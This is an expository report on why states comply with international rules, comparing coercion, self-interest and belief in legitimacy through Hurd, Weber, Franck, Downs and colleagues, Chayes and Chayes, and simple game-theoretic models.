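# Sociological legitimacy and why states comply with international authority

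## Legitimacy, authority and the three reasons for obeying

Sociological legitimacy is the belief, among those subject to a rule or a ruler, that they ought to obey it. Sociologists first used the idea to explain why people obey governments, churches and employers. Since about 1990 a growing literature has applied it to states, whose obedience is harder to explain because no government above them enforces the rules as courts and police do within a country. Yet the international lawyer Louis Henkin judged that nearly all states keep nearly all of their obligations.

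In *Legitimacy and Authority in International Politics* (1999), the political scientist Ian Hurd sorted the possible reasons for obeying into three kinds. A state may obey because it fears punishment by a stronger party (coercion), because it calculates that obeying serves its interests (self-interest), or because it believes that it ought to (legitimacy). Hurd took the list from the study of domestic politics, where it is uncontroversial that a classroom, a crime syndicate or a government relies on some mixture of all three. He complained that scholars of world politics had mostly worked with the first two.

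### Power, authority and two kinds of legitimacy

Compliance means behaviour that matches a rule or command, whatever the motive. Authority is a narrower concept. In *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, the German sociologist Max Weber (1922) defined power as the probability that someone can carry out their will despite resistance, on any basis. He distinguished this from authority, in which a group obeys commands because they are commands. Weber did not count a large bank's ability to force smaller banks into a cartel as authority. It would become authority if the large bank's managers could give the others orders and expect obedience whatever the orders contained. The same distinction applies to states. A country whose market everyone needs can dictate terms of trade, but it has authority only if others treat its instructions as a reason to act.

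Weber also thought that custom and personal advantage were too unreliable a basis for lasting rule, and that rulers normally need people to believe in their legitimacy as well. Hurd defines authority as power that those subject to it accept as rightful, which makes the phrase "legitimate authority" redundant.

Moral legitimacy concerns whether a ruler has the right to rule, whatever anyone believes. The legal scholar C. A. Thomas (2013), in *The Concept of Legitimacy and International Law*, describes it as a property that signifies a moral obligation to submit or lend support. Sociological legitimacy is people's belief that a ruler has that right, which an observer can record without sharing. Weber therefore treated prophets, war heroes and demagogues alike, since only their followers' regard for them counted. A ruler can have one kind of legitimacy without the other. Thomas uses the term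 "false legitimacy" for a system whose subjects still believe that it honours principles it violates. In this report, "legitimacy" without an adjective means sociological legitimacy.

Neighbouring fields use the term "legitimacy" more loosely. In *Managing Legitimacy*, the organizational sociologist Mark Suchman (1995) distinguishes pragmatic legitimacy, which rests on the audience's self-interest, from moral legitimacy, which rests on approval, and cognitive legitimacy, which rests on being taken for granted. In Hurd's scheme, the pragmatic form is self-interest rather than legitimacy. The moral form still depends on what people believe, so it does not show that a ruler has the right to rule.

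People can also hold separate beliefs about the legitimacy of different things in the same episode. Thomas gives the example of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which critics could condemn as illegitimate while still recognizing the United States as a legitimate state and major power.

### Obeying from fear

Coercion works through an imbalance of physical strength. The weaker state obeys because it fears what the stronger one will do, and it cares about the content of a rule only to know which acts will be punished. Hurd's model for coercion is Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan* (1651), in which people hand almost all their means of force to one sovereign. This leaves them little force to use against each other and gives the sovereign enough to overpower them all. They are obliged to obey only while the sovereign keeps that overwhelming strength.

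A ruler who relies on fear has to keep paying for surveillance and the capacity to punish, because compliance should drop wherever the ruler isn't watching. Hurd adds that punishment breeds resentment, so each use of force makes unforced compliance less likely the next time. Fear is also a poor motive for anything that requires initiative, so a threat can more easily keep a state from crossing a border than make it an energetic ally.

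### Obeying because it pays

A self-interested state obeys when it expects to do better by obeying than by any alternative. The ruler must arrange the incentives, and Immanuel Kant thought that good arrangements could keep the peace even among devils. The ruler must also keep supplying benefits. Hurd expects the members of such an order to recalculate constantly and to leave as soon as they find a better option.

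When states comply for their own benefit, whether they do so unobserved depends on where the benefit comes from. A state that keeps to an agreed radio frequency so that its own broadcasts get through will do so even when nobody is watching, because a breach would disrupt them. A state that keeps a promise only for the sake of its reputation loses its reason to do so once it is sure that no one will find out.

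Fear and self-interest both involve weighing consequences, but Hurd separates them by outcome. Coercion leaves a state worse off than it was before, even if giving in was its wisest choice, while self-interested compliance leaves it better off than any available alternative would. Because these definitions use different baselines, a state that cedes territory to avoid an invasion fits both. Comparing the outcome with the state's position before the stronger party acted is the more useful test, but it still leaves hard cases. When a large importer threatens to end another country's trade preferences, the threat looks like punishment if the preferences count as part of the starting position, and like an ordinary change of price if they do not.

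### Having interests and being self-interested

In Hurd's account, a state that accepts a rule as legitimate still pursues its interests, although readers often take legitimacy to mean setting them aside. States pursue goals in all three of his models, and saying that a state follows its interests does not specify those goals. A self-interested state, in his strict sense, values other states' welfare and the rules themselves only as means to its own benefit, and it reconsiders every rule at every decision. A state that merely has interests takes at least some rules for granted and tries to improve its position within them.

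Two hypothetical countries under the same fishing quota both want more fish. One bargains hard each year for a larger share but never considers ignoring the quota, while the other asks each season whether honouring it is still worthwhile. Their catches may be identical in a quiet year, but only the second country is self-interested in Hurd's sense. He argues that without some such distinction, no conceivable behaviour could count against the claim that states act from self-interest, because any goal would qualify as self-interested.

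### Obeying from belief

The first country's attitude comes from internalization, in which an outside rule becomes part of how the state defines its own interests. The state then obeys as a matter of course and deliberates only when it considers disobeying. It can therefore be expected to comply even when nobody is watching, and to keep complying if the consequences of a breach change moderately.

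Weber observed that every system of rule tries to cultivate belief in its own rightfulness, a process called legitimation. Hurd judges that legitimacy takes more resources than coercion in the short run but fewer in the long run, when the ruler needs to police only the occasional deviant. Belief also constrains the ruler. Hurd points out that people can be led to break laws that conflict with their convictions about what is rightful, so a state that accepts an organization's founding charter may refuse an order that it thinks the charter forbids.

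In practice the three motives mix and change over time. Hurd thinks most social structures begin in coercion or self-interest and acquire a basis in belief later. Peters and Karlsson Schaffer (2013), in *The Turn to Authority beyond States*, object that much of his argument depends on keeping the three conceptually separate, when real subjects may act from belief and from a calculation of rewards and punishments at once. In their view, scholars who define authority strictly against coercion and self-interest may find almost no cases of it, while those who let it rest on self-interested consent backed by force can no longer tell it from domination. Hurd answers that his categories are ideal types, simplified models that should not be expected to occur in pure form. That is a fair defence of the vocabulary, but it makes the interesting question about any actual rule how much obedience would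 remain if the threats and payments stopped.

Habit complicates that question. Thomas treats it as a fourth reason for obeying, the unthinking continuation of a response that may have begun in fear, calculation or belief. According to the commentary *Legitimacy, power, and authority*, Weber's scheme treats an order that people follow from habit as more stable than one they follow for its usefulness, but less stable than one they feel is binding. Habit and internalized belief look alike from outside until something disturbs them. A habit that started in fear should lapse once the state notices that the enforcer has gone, while a conviction should persist.

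### A worked example

Suppose breaking a rule would gain a state 10 units of whatever it values, and the penalty for getting caught is 40. A calculating state multiplies the penalty by the chance of detection and compares the result with the gain.

- With a 0.5 chance of detection, the expected penalty is 0.5 × 40 = 20. That outweighs the gain of 10, and fear suffices.
- With a 0.1 chance, the expected penalty is 0.1 × 40 = 4. Fear fails, and the state breaks the rule.

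The break-even chance is 10 ÷ 40, or one in four. An enforcer that detects only one breach in ten would have to raise the penalty above 100 to get the same obedience, which helps explain why rule by fear takes so many resources.

Self-interest can also give the state a reason to comply. If it broke the rule, it would lose future dealings with partners who no longer trusted it, an average loss of 8 after allowing for the chance that they never find out. At a detection rate of 0.1, the total expected loss is 4 + 8 = 12, which exceeds the gain of 10, so the state complies again. Neither loss would have been enough alone. The result is fragile, however, because the state breaks the rule if the gain rises to 13, or if the enforcer stops looking and the expected loss falls to 8.

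A state that has internalized the rule does not make this calculation, so its conduct should be the same whether the detection rate is 0.5, 0.1 or zero.

Hurd argues that internalizing a rule changes what a state wants before it compares any options. The rule changes how the state defines its interests, not the payoff attached to each choice. This is his main reason for not treating the discomfort of doing wrong as one more cost in the arithmetic. If that discomfort were counted and worth 7, the total at a detection rate of 0.1 would be 4 + 7 = 11 even without the lost dealings, and the state would comply. Hurd therefore also rejects the common formula that legitimacy shows its strength when a state obeys against its interests, since a state that has taken the rule into its interests sees no conflict to overcome. Adding the discomfort as a cost is also a flawed method, because an observer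 who may choose its size after the event can fit it to any act of obedience without explaining why the state obeyed.

Hurd writes of the "psychic costs" of breaking an internalized rule, and he concedes that a state which merely has interests will also break a rule if the payoff is high enough. A modeller could answer that a large cost is enough to describe a state that has internalized a rule. For a single decision the modeller is right, because a discomfort of 7 and a firm conviction lead to the same act. Over many decisions, the two accounts predict different behaviour. A state with a discomfort of 7 weighs the rule every time, and a rise in the gain from 10 to 12 leads it to break the rule. A state with a conviction should not respond to such shifts, because it is not weighing the gains, and should start to calculate only when something extraordinary forces the question. The claim that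 legitimacy is more than another cost is thus a claim about how states decide, which is notoriously hard to prove.

### Believing, and knowing that others believe

A state may also obey a rule it does not believe in because it knows that others believe in it. Weber saw that people can pretend to be loyal out of opportunism, or submit because they have no acceptable alternative. He was concerned with whether enough people treated the ruler's claim as valid.

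Organization theorists have since given the parts separate names. *Legitimacy Revisited*, an article on how people judge organizations, uses "propriety" for an individual's own belief that something is appropriate, "validity" for the collective perception that it is, and "consensus" for the actual agreement among individual beliefs. Validity and consensus can diverge. For example, every government at a conference might privately doubt a rule but follow it anyway, believing that the others accept it.

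In the sum above, a state that itself believes the rule is right does not weigh whether to obey it, whereas a state that knows other states believe this counts their reaction as a loss from breaking the rule. The lost dealings worth 8 may exist only because the state's partners think the rule is right and would shun whoever broke it. Peters and Karlsson Schaffer quote a later book in which Hurd argues that a common belief changes the situation even for those who do not hold it, because it changes what everyone expects of everyone else. Legitimacy can therefore sustain a rule even when some states are purely self-interested.

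Japan's conduct in 1994 shows how hard it is to separate belief in legitimacy from self-interest. The United Nations Security Council was considering sanctions on North Korea over its nuclear programme. To be effective, the sanctions would have had to stop Koreans living in Japan from sending home between $600 million and $1.8 billion a year, when North Korea's economy was about $20 billion. Japan opposed strong sanctions and worked to delay or dilute them, but it declared publicly that it would abide by whatever the Council decided. Hurd first presents this as a strong sign that Japan accepted the Council's authority, then allows that Japan may have wanted to look like a good member of the community and so improve its case for a permanent seat. The episode is good evidence that Japan knew other states regarded Council decisions as legitimate, since both readings imply it, but much weaker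 evidence that Japan regarded them as legitimate itself.

Seeing others accept an authority can also lead an actor to believe that it is legitimate. Thaler (2026), in *Microlevel Judgments of Organizational Legitimacy*, studies how signs of collective approval shape what individuals consider proper, and distinguishes approval by authorities from endorsement by others. That research concerns people judging organizations, and it is an open question whether governments learn in the same way. The answer depends on what it means for a government to believe something.

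### Whose belief counts as the state's

Hurd treats the state as a single actor that can "feel" the pull of a rule, and he calls this a contentious working assumption. It is false if taken literally, because saying that a state believes in a rule is shorthand for a claim about its leaders, officials or public, and these groups may disagree. Weber made a similar point about rulers. A ruler who is sure of his guards can drop all pretence of legitimacy towards a helpless population, but the terms on which the guards accept him still shape how he rules.

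The group whose acceptance matters can also change. Thomas describes how for decades the world trading system needed acceptance only from a small circle of trade officials, diplomats, lobbyists and academics. Its formal members were states throughout, but human rights activists, environmental groups and officials from developing countries started to judge it by other standards when its rules began to affect public health and the environment.

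Which of the three reasons applies can depend on which group is examined. A president who regards a treaty as worthless may still keep it because voters think it is binding and would punish a breach. The president is then acting from self-interest, although the voters are acting from belief. Hurd classifies this kind of constraint as self-interest, which makes sense if the state is its leader but much less sense if the state includes its citizens. Anyone who claims that a country obeys out of belief should therefore say who holds the belief and how they affect the decision.

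Eyal and Fu (2025) raise a deeper objection, calling psychological belief "a very flimsy basis" for a theory of legitimacy because beliefs are hard to observe and can change. The objection may have less force against states than against individuals, because officials write accepted rules into statutes, manuals and training courses that outlast any minister's opinion. The lawyer Harold Koh, whose work Thomas discusses, argues that repeated legal procedure leads officials to accept the framework behind it. A foreign ministry can then go on treating a rule as binding after everyone who first argued for it has retired, although it is then hard to tell whether it does so from belief or only from habit.

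## The view that states obey from fear or because it pays

Many scholars hold that fear and advantage already explain what states do, so a foreign ministry's belief that a rule is rightful adds nothing an observer could detect. Realists, who treat power as the main force in world politics, emphasize fear, while rationalists emphasize incentives, which can lead even states of equal strength to keep their promises.

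### Rules that follow power

The Greek historian Thucydides gave the argument from fear its classic form in his *History of the Peloponnesian War*. In 416 BC Athens sent a fleet to the small island of Melos and demanded submission and tribute. The Athenian envoys did not claim a right to rule. They said that justice matters only between equals in power, and that otherwise the strong do what they can and the weak put up with it. The Melians refused, and after a siege the Athenians killed the men and enslaved the women and children. Even overwhelming force does not guarantee compliance, since Athens had to conquer the island after its threats failed.

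Hobbes held that agreements are only words unless they can be enforced by force. In *Leviathan*, people consent to their sovereign only from fear, but Hobbes thought that a promise made from fear was binding. Most modern readers conclude instead that consent under threat is not consent. This matters for international law because its most basic principle, according to Chayes and Chayes (1993) in *On Compliance*, is that only a state's own consent can bind it. If a weak state signs a treaty because it is afraid to refuse, its signature reflects the other side's greater power rather than its own consent.

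The English legal philosopher John Austin defined law in 1832 as a sovereign's command backed by the threat of a penalty. No sovereign commands states, so he classed international law as a form of morality. Hurd places Austin in the same tradition as Hobbes and cites the legal theorist Philip Soper's remark that some victims may sympathize with a mugger's plight, but nobody would conclude that muggings are not coercive. A weak country could likewise be coerced even if its officials sincerely approve of the order they live under. Their approval would not explain their obedience if they would have obeyed without it.

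Twentieth-century realists did not deny that states mostly obey international law. *Compliance with International Agreements* (Simmons 1998) cites Hans Morgenthau's admission that states had scrupulously observed it in most instances for four centuries. Morgenthau attributed this to shared interests and the prevailing distribution of power, and he thought governments were always anxious to escape the law's restraints. Raymond Aron, a French realist, conceded that law covered a growing share of dealings between states, but he judged it by crises in which a legal duty conflicted with a major power's vital interests, rather than by peaceful periods and secondary problems.

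Realists can explain obedience even when no one makes an open threat. Strong states have more say over the rules, which therefore seldom forbid what those states most want to do, and weaker states can foresee what would happen if they disobeyed. Chayes and Chayes report that American pressure in the 1970s ended South Korean and Taiwanese programmes to build reprocessing plants, which can extract plutonium for weapons from spent nuclear fuel. A simple count of compliance with the Non-Proliferation Treaty would include both as compliant members without recording that pressure.

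The negotiations over the law of the sea fit the argument less well. A caucus of landlocked and geographically disadvantaged states, including Switzerland, Uganda, Nepal and Bolivia, held a crucial strategic position in the talks. If the rules had simply mirrored power, these states would have had nothing to bargain with. A new American administration did reject the resulting convention after more than ten years of talks, as a realist would expect of a major power.

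### Promises that pay

Fear of a stronger state cannot explain why states of similar strength keep their word to each other. The legal scholar Andrew Guzman, in *How International Law Works* (2008), traced this to reciprocity, retaliation and reputation. If a country breaks a trade agreement by taxing its partner's steel, the partner may reciprocate by dropping its own tariff promises because the deal no longer benefits it. It may also retaliate, accepting some harm to itself in order to hurt the offender and change its conduct. The offender may also lose reputation, leading governments with no stake in steel to demand tougher terms from it.

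Reputation in this sense is a prediction of how a state will behave. Dothan, Kovac and Spruk, in *Compliance with International Law in a Dynamic Equilibrium*, summarize Guzman's theory as one about patience. A state that accepts an immediate loss to keep its word shows that it values future gains, and its partners infer that it will not abandon the next agreement for a quick gain. The theory also implies that breaches can spread, because a state that deals with violators has an incentive to violate in return. To study this, Dothan and colleagues use votes on 188 UN General Assembly resolutions about breaches of international law between 1946 and 2023, and treat a vote to condemn the violator as a sign of compliance. This measure is weak because a government can condemn another country's invasion while breaking its own treaties.

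These incentives are weak for some treaties and can even be counterproductive. Reciprocity does not protect human rights agreements, because a government would hardly respond to another's use of torture by torturing its own citizens. The legal scholar Oona Hathaway, whose work Dothan and colleagues cite, found that some states take on obligations they do not intend to fulfil because signing alone improves their reputation.

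Jack Goldsmith and Eric Posner took a harder line in *The Limits of International Law* (2005). They argued that what people call compliance arises in four kinds of situation, none of which requires a sense of obligation:

- Coincidence of interest, where each state does what it would have done anyway. A navy may spare the enemy's small fishing boats because they are not worth a warship's time.
- Coordination, where each state wants to do whatever the others do, as when ships agree on which side to pass.
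- Cooperation, where each state would gain by cheating once but would lose more when the other cheated back.
- Coercion, where a strong state makes a weaker one act against its own interests.

Goldsmith and Posner deliberately excluded a preference for obeying international law from a state's interests. Their theory therefore fails if states follow a rule when none of the four situations applies.

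They also doubted that treaties can solve problems that require many states to act together. *The Promise of International Law*, a review of their book in the *Virginia Law Review*, argues that there is no theoretical reason to think international law is ineffective, whether the problem involves two states or many. People who explain compliance by self-interest therefore disagree about how much of it self-interest can produce.

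### When cheating does not pay

The claim that self-interested states can keep a promise without a world government rests on a result from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose outcomes depend on what others choose. Suppose two states have agreed to keep their tariffs low, and each year each state either keeps the agreement or breaks it. A state receives R if both keep it, P if both break it, and T if it alone breaks it. T is larger than R, R is larger than P, and a state that alone keeps the agreement receives the least. So in any single year a state does better by breaking the agreement, whatever the other does.

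Now let the dealings continue with no known end. The discount factor, written δ, is the value a state puts on a benefit next year as a fraction of the same benefit today. Suppose that each state keeps the agreement until the other breaks it, and then never keeps it again. A state that always keeps faith receives

R + δR + δ²R + … = R / (1 − δ).

A state that cheats now receives T once and P ever after:

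T + δP + δ²P + … = T + δP / (1 − δ).

Keeping faith is at least as good when the first sum is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) gives R ≥ T − δT + δP, which rearranges to

δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

The numerator is the one-off gain from cheating, and the denominator is that gain plus R − P, the yearly loss once trust is gone.

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the threshold discount factor is (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5. A state with a discount factor of 0.6 gets 3 / 0.4 = 7.5 from keeping the agreement and 5 + 0.6 / 0.4 = 6.5 from cheating, so it keeps the agreement. A less patient state with a factor of 0.4 gets 5 from keeping it and about 5.67 from cheating, so it cheats. The choice also depends on T, the temptation to cheat. If T rises to 9, the threshold becomes 6 / 8 = 0.75, and the state with a factor of 0.6 cheats too.

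The condition shows only that cooperation can last. If each state expects the other to cheat, cheating is the best reply at any discount factor, and mutual cheating is just as stable as mutual good faith. States therefore need a shared expectation about which pattern they are in. Hurd suggests that legitimacy could supply part of this background knowledge. Rationalists have an answer that assumes less, since a treaty or an international institution can serve as what Simmons calls a focal point for acceptable behaviour even if nobody thinks the rule is right.

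### What a high rate of compliance proves

States keep many treaties that have almost no provision for enforcement, but this may be a selection effect rather than evidence against theories built on penalties. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, compared dismissing enforcement on this evidence to judging school orchestras by counting their mistakes. In their story, a school board member finds that orchestras in her district play as accurately as those next door despite 75 per cent fewer rehearsals. She concludes that rehearsals are useless, overlooking the possibility that her orchestras switched to easier pieces. States likewise choose which treaties to sign and seldom spend years negotiating one that they expect to break, so a treaty may get credit for behaviour that its members would have shown anyway.

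Downs and colleagues define the depth of cooperation as the extent to which a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. They modelled two states that would each charge a 100 per cent tariff without an agreement, with a discount factor of 0.95. The threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to deter cheating on a 5 per cent tariff cut, but even the threat of permanent retaliation is not enough for a cut deeper than 37.19 per cent. The exact ceiling depends on the payoffs they assumed, but deeper treaties are generally harder to enforce because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty.

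The history of arms control gives this view some support. In 1972 the first strategic arms agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union froze land-based missile launchers when the Americans were building none. Its successor would have allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to rise by 50 to 70 per cent. Trade commitments did deepen, and enforcement grew with them. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, members used authorized sanctions only once, partly because the accused state could veto them. When governments created the World Trade Organization in the 1990s, they made permission to retaliate automatic unless every member opposed it.

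From 1954 to 1978, international rules limited the oil that tankers could discharge at sea, but tankers commonly discharged several times the limit. Governments then required separate ballast tanks and allowed ports to detain ships that lacked the right certificate. A day's detention cost an operator about $20,000, and compliance became almost perfect. The new rules made violations easier to detect as well as more expensive, so punishment alone may not explain the improvement. Downs and colleagues claim only that inspection would have achieved little without punishment.

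The hardest cases for Downs and colleagues are the deep arms treaties that had no enforcement provisions. One eliminated a whole class of missiles in Europe, and another cut strategic warheads by 40 per cent. They reply that the Soviet political system changed so much that Moscow's earlier conduct no longer shows what it would have done without the treaties. That is plausible for the warhead cuts of the early 1990s but less so for the missile treaty, signed in 1987. Their argument also depends heavily on what states would have done without a treaty, which nobody can observe.

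Compliance with a shallow treaty is equally poor evidence for legitimacy and for self-interest, because it tests neither. Downs and colleagues also concede that technology, prices, political change at home and new ideas have done more for cooperation than enforcement and dispute settlement combined. Ideas can change what states want, so this concession allows a role for belief, which their model omits.

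### Vague rules, weak capacity and delay

Downs and colleagues argued against what they called the managerial school, which treats a breach as a problem to solve rather than an offence to punish. Its leading members, the lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, openly assume that states have a general propensity to comply. In their view, counting cases could not settle whether this is true. They ask how one would weigh Iraq's unbroken respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. They argue that it is equally impossible to test the realist claim that states break their word whenever it suits them.

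Part of their case for the assumption does not depend on belief in legitimacy. Officials have little time, and following an established rule takes less work than recalculating its benefits each time. A self-interested government could therefore comply out of routine for years.

Chayes and Chayes then argue that most breaches do not come from a decision to cheat. Treaty language is often vague, sometimes because the negotiators could not agree on anything clearer. For example, world trade rules prohibited import quotas, so American lawyers devised an arrangement under which Japanese steel producers "volunteered" to limit their sales. It was debatable whether this broke the rules. Some governments lack the means to comply. Four years after the signing of the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, only about half its members had fully reported their consumption of the chemicals it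 restricts. Experts found that most of the others were developing countries without the necessary skills. Industries and laws also take time to change, so measuring compliance soon after a treaty is signed makes it look worse than it is.

They also reject perfect obedience as the standard. American drivers commonly exceed the speed limit by about ten miles an hour, and the police accept this as long as speeding stays within bounds. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a radar at Krasnoyarsk, some seven hundred kilometres from the nearest border, although a missile defence treaty required such radars to be on the edge of the country. The United States protested for years but never seriously considered leaving the treaty, and Moscow eventually admitted the breach and agreed to remove the radar.

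Downs and colleagues respond with violations that neither confusion nor poverty can credibly excuse. Between the world wars, naval powers that had promised to limit their fleets built cruisers as much as a fifth heavier than they announced, and Japan often hid its violations. Governments have also broken trade rules because domestic producers demanded protection and could reward the politicians who gave it. Weak capacity cannot explain a secretly enlarged warship the way it can explain a missing report from an understaffed ministry. The managerial account is therefore more convincing for treaties that require a state to regulate its own farms and factories than for those where the government controls the conduct itself and gains by cheating.

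The two sides even read the Montreal Protocol differently. Chayes and Chayes present it as a treaty that began modestly and grew stricter. A 1985 convention imposed no substantive duties, the 1987 protocol required a 50 per cent cut in the main ozone-destroying chemicals, and by 1990 the members had agreed to phase them out. Downs and colleagues cite economists who thought the protocol mostly recorded reductions that polluters were already willing to make, and they note that most of the cuts came before ratification. If the economists were right, the treaty's success is weak evidence about why states keep promises that demand a lot of them.

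### Order in exchange for deference

The political scientist David Lake, in *Hierarchy in International Relations* (2009), tries to explain authority as an exchange. A dominant state supplies order, such as protection from attack and stable rules for trade. In return, subordinate states accept that it has a right to issue certain commands and that they have a duty to obey. Lake finds that countries more closely subordinate to the United States spend less on their own defence, as they would if they relied on American protection. But relying on protection does not show that they believe in a duty to obey, since customers also rely on their suppliers. A state that obeys only while protection is worth more than the independence it gives up is keeping a bargain. The relationship would be legitimate if the state kept obeying when protection temporarily failed, because it still thought the dominant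 state entitled to command. Lake also argues that groups which build their businesses and careers around an order acquire a stake in preserving it. This helps explain why such orders last, but these groups still have an interest in obeying, so the exchange by itself does not show that anyone has come to believe in a duty.

### What fear and interest leave to explain

Powerful states seek acceptance even when their strength would seem to make it unnecessary. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council insisted that defeated Iraq formally accept the terms of the ceasefire. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the Kennedy administration obtained a vote of the Organization of American States before stopping ships on their way to Cuba. Chayes and Chayes recount that Robert Kennedy later said the vote had changed the American position from that of "an outlaw". A realist can reasonably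 reply that signatures and votes are easy ways to reduce resistance, but this assumes that other actors' resistance depends on whether an action looks rightful. Their beliefs about what is rightful are then part of the explanation, even if the powerful state does not share them.

Some rationalists have also found that enforcement may weaken the cooperation it should protect. In *Self-Enforcing International Agreements and the Limits of Coercion*, Scott and Stephan report some evidence from private contracts that coercive penalties can crowd out self-enforcement, in which the parties hold each other to a deal without outside help. They explore whether the same could happen between states and find that the answer depends on each agreement's aims and setting. They conclude that domestic courts should generally not enforce an international agreement unless its framers clearly asked for it. Their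 book *The Limits of Leviathan* offers a framework to explain how institutional enforcement can go too far and hold back cooperation. Goldsmith, a sceptic about international law, praised the book as realistic.

An experiment by Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini, reported in *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), shows the effect in individuals. When day-care centres in Haifa began to fine parents who collected their children late, lateness increased, and it stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. This contradicts the simplest model of self-interest, in which adding a penalty never makes an act more attractive. One interpretation is that parents had felt obliged to be punctual, and that the fine turned this obligation into a charge they could choose to pay.

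Rationalists can also explain this result. A small fine may have taught parents that nothing worse would follow, and they would have remembered this after the fine ended. Between states, outside enforcement could also make reputations less informative, because a government that keeps its word under threat shows little about whether it would do so freely. Its partners would then have less reason to trust it, and it would gain less from being trustworthy. Crowding out is therefore evidence against the crude idea that more punishment always produces more obedience, but it does not by itself show that anyone has stopped believing in the rule.

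## The view that states obey rules they believe are right

Scholars who treat legitimacy as a cause in its own right accept that states fear punishment and count benefits, but argue that states also keep some rules when neither motive is strong enough to explain it. The American lawyer Thomas Franck made this case at length in *The Power of Legitimacy among Nations* (1990), and what a later scholar, Thomas, calls a "veritable explosion" of scholarship followed. Lawyers had been slow to ask why anyone should comply with international law. Thomas suggests that they were distracted by their long effort to prove, against Austin, that it was more than a kind of morality.

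Hurd reports that Franck also thought relations between states should be the best place to observe obedience to rules for their own sake, because no world government enforces those rules.

### Franck's four properties

Franck argued that a rule pulls states towards compliance when they believe it came about and operates through a process they accept as right. He named four properties that strengthen this pull.

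Determinacy is the clarity of a rule's text. A 1958 treaty let coastal states claim the seabed to a depth of 200 metres, or as far beyond that as they could exploit it, so the limit moved outward with every advance in drilling. A zone measured as 200 nautical miles from the coast leaves much less to argue about. But a clear rule can be too rigid. A ban on foreign warships in a strait would apply even to one that was sinking, and adding sensible exceptions requires somebody whom all sides trust to apply them.

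Symbolic validation is the use of ritual and pedigree to signal that a rule or institution is authentic. When a new country takes its seat at the United Nations, the ceremony signals that other governments should treat it as a state. Careless use weakens such signals, as when Soviet Ukraine and Byelorussia became founding members in 1945 although Moscow ran their foreign policy.

Coherence means that a rule treats like cases alike and follows from a principle. Franck drew on the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who asked why people would object to a law that banned racial discrimination on buses but allowed it in restaurants. Many opponents of discrimination would find such a "checkerboard" law less acceptable than no law, even though they ought to prefer a partial ban.

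Adherence is a rule's connection to the more general rules about how states make, interpret and apply law. A ratified treaty has much more adherence than an informal understanding between two ministers, because it rests on the older rule that treaties are binding.

Franck's 1988 article gives an example from the Iran-Iraq War. The US Defense Department wanted to stop a ship carrying Chinese Silkworm missiles to Iran, where they would endanger American vessels in the Persian Gulf. The State Department objected that a seizure on the high seas would amount to a blockade and therefore an act of war. The United States let the ship continue. The law shaped the debate in Washington, but officials who only wanted to avoid a war with Iran could have made the same objection.

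The four properties have a similar weakness as evidence. Cheating is easier to spot when a rule is clear, and other states' reactions are easier to predict when it is coherent, so a purely calculating government would also have more reason to obey such a rule. A finding that states obey clear rules more often than vague ones would therefore fit both Franck's view and that of his rationalist critics. Symbolic validation is more useful for separating the two views, since a ceremony changes neither the penalty for a breach nor the chance of detection. However, a calculating state can still learn from a ceremony what other states are likely to do.

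### How an outside rule becomes a state's own

Franck's properties describe rules rather than the governments that come to believe in them. Hurd thinks a state can internalize rules one at a time, as when it accepts a single decision of an international organization. He thinks it can also internalize rules in general, when it comes to see itself as the kind of country that follows rules and stops questioning each one.

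A dominant state can try to produce such beliefs abroad. In *Socialization and Hegemonic Power* (1990), the political scientists G. John Ikenberry and Charles Kupchan argue that dominant states rule by changing what foreign leaders believe as well as by offering rewards and threats. They call the process socialization and describe three routes, which differ in whether belief or policy changes first:

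- Normative persuasion. Foreign leaders adopt the dominant state's principles through contact and argument, and then change their policies to match.
- External inducement. The dominant state uses economic and military incentives to change the policies, and the leaders come to believe in the principles afterwards.
- Internal reconstruction. The dominant state occupies or governs the weaker one and rebuilds its institutions, and local politicians who work within them gradually accept the ideas behind them.

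Persuasion alone has often failed. European crowds cheered Woodrow Wilson in the winter of 1918–19, but the British and French leaders he negotiated with did not adopt his idea of a new world order. Ikenberry and Kupchan conclude that the beliefs of elites matter more than those of the public, and that socialization happens mainly after wars and crises, when old ruling groups have lost their standing. They also find that socialization usually starts with material pressure. After 1945, American loans and aid drew Western European governments into a system of open trade, and many of them later defended its principles as their own.

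The occupation of Germany is an example of reconstruction. Ikenberry and Kupchan describe the occupation's central legacy as a decentralized political system with a federal government of limited powers. Germans have kept and defended that system long after the occupiers lost the power to impose it. This is better evidence that they believe in the system than anything they did under occupation.

This evidence is inconclusive because the incentives never fully stopped. American troops stayed in Germany, and access to the American market remained valuable to all of Western Europe. Pressure can also change a country's official beliefs without changing anyone's mind, as when aid helps politicians who already favour open trade win elections. To support their claim that socialization produces results beyond what incentives explain, Ikenberry and Kupchan therefore need cases in which the incentives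 ended and the policy survived.

A government may also adopt a rule because the governments around it have done so. The legal scholars Ryan Goodman and Derek Jinks call this acculturation and distinguish it from persuasion, in which a government accepts a rule after judging the reasons for it to be good. An acculturated government conforms because it wants to belong to a group and is uncomfortable standing out, and it may never examine the reasons. The political scientist Martha Finnemore described a likely case. After UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, began to promote national science policy in the 1950s, governments set up science bureaucracies regardless of how much science they had to administer.

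The difference between persuasion and conformity matters most when the group changes. If most countries abandoned a ban on some weapon, a government persuaded that the weapon was wrong would be likely to keep the ban, while one that had only conformed would be likely to abandon it too. Conformity also does not fit neatly into Hurd's three categories. A government that conforms only to avoid embarrassment is acting from self-interest, but one that is so used to the group's practice that it no longer notices an alternative has internalized the rule without being convinced it is right.

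### The cost of ruling without legitimacy

Dominant states have good reason to seek legitimacy. Hurd relies on the political scientists Robert Dahl and Charles Lindblom, who accepted that control is possible without legitimacy but thought that its absence places a heavy burden on whoever is in control. They wrote that organizations need legitimacy when they require "enthusiasm, loyalty, discretion, decentralization, and careful judgment".

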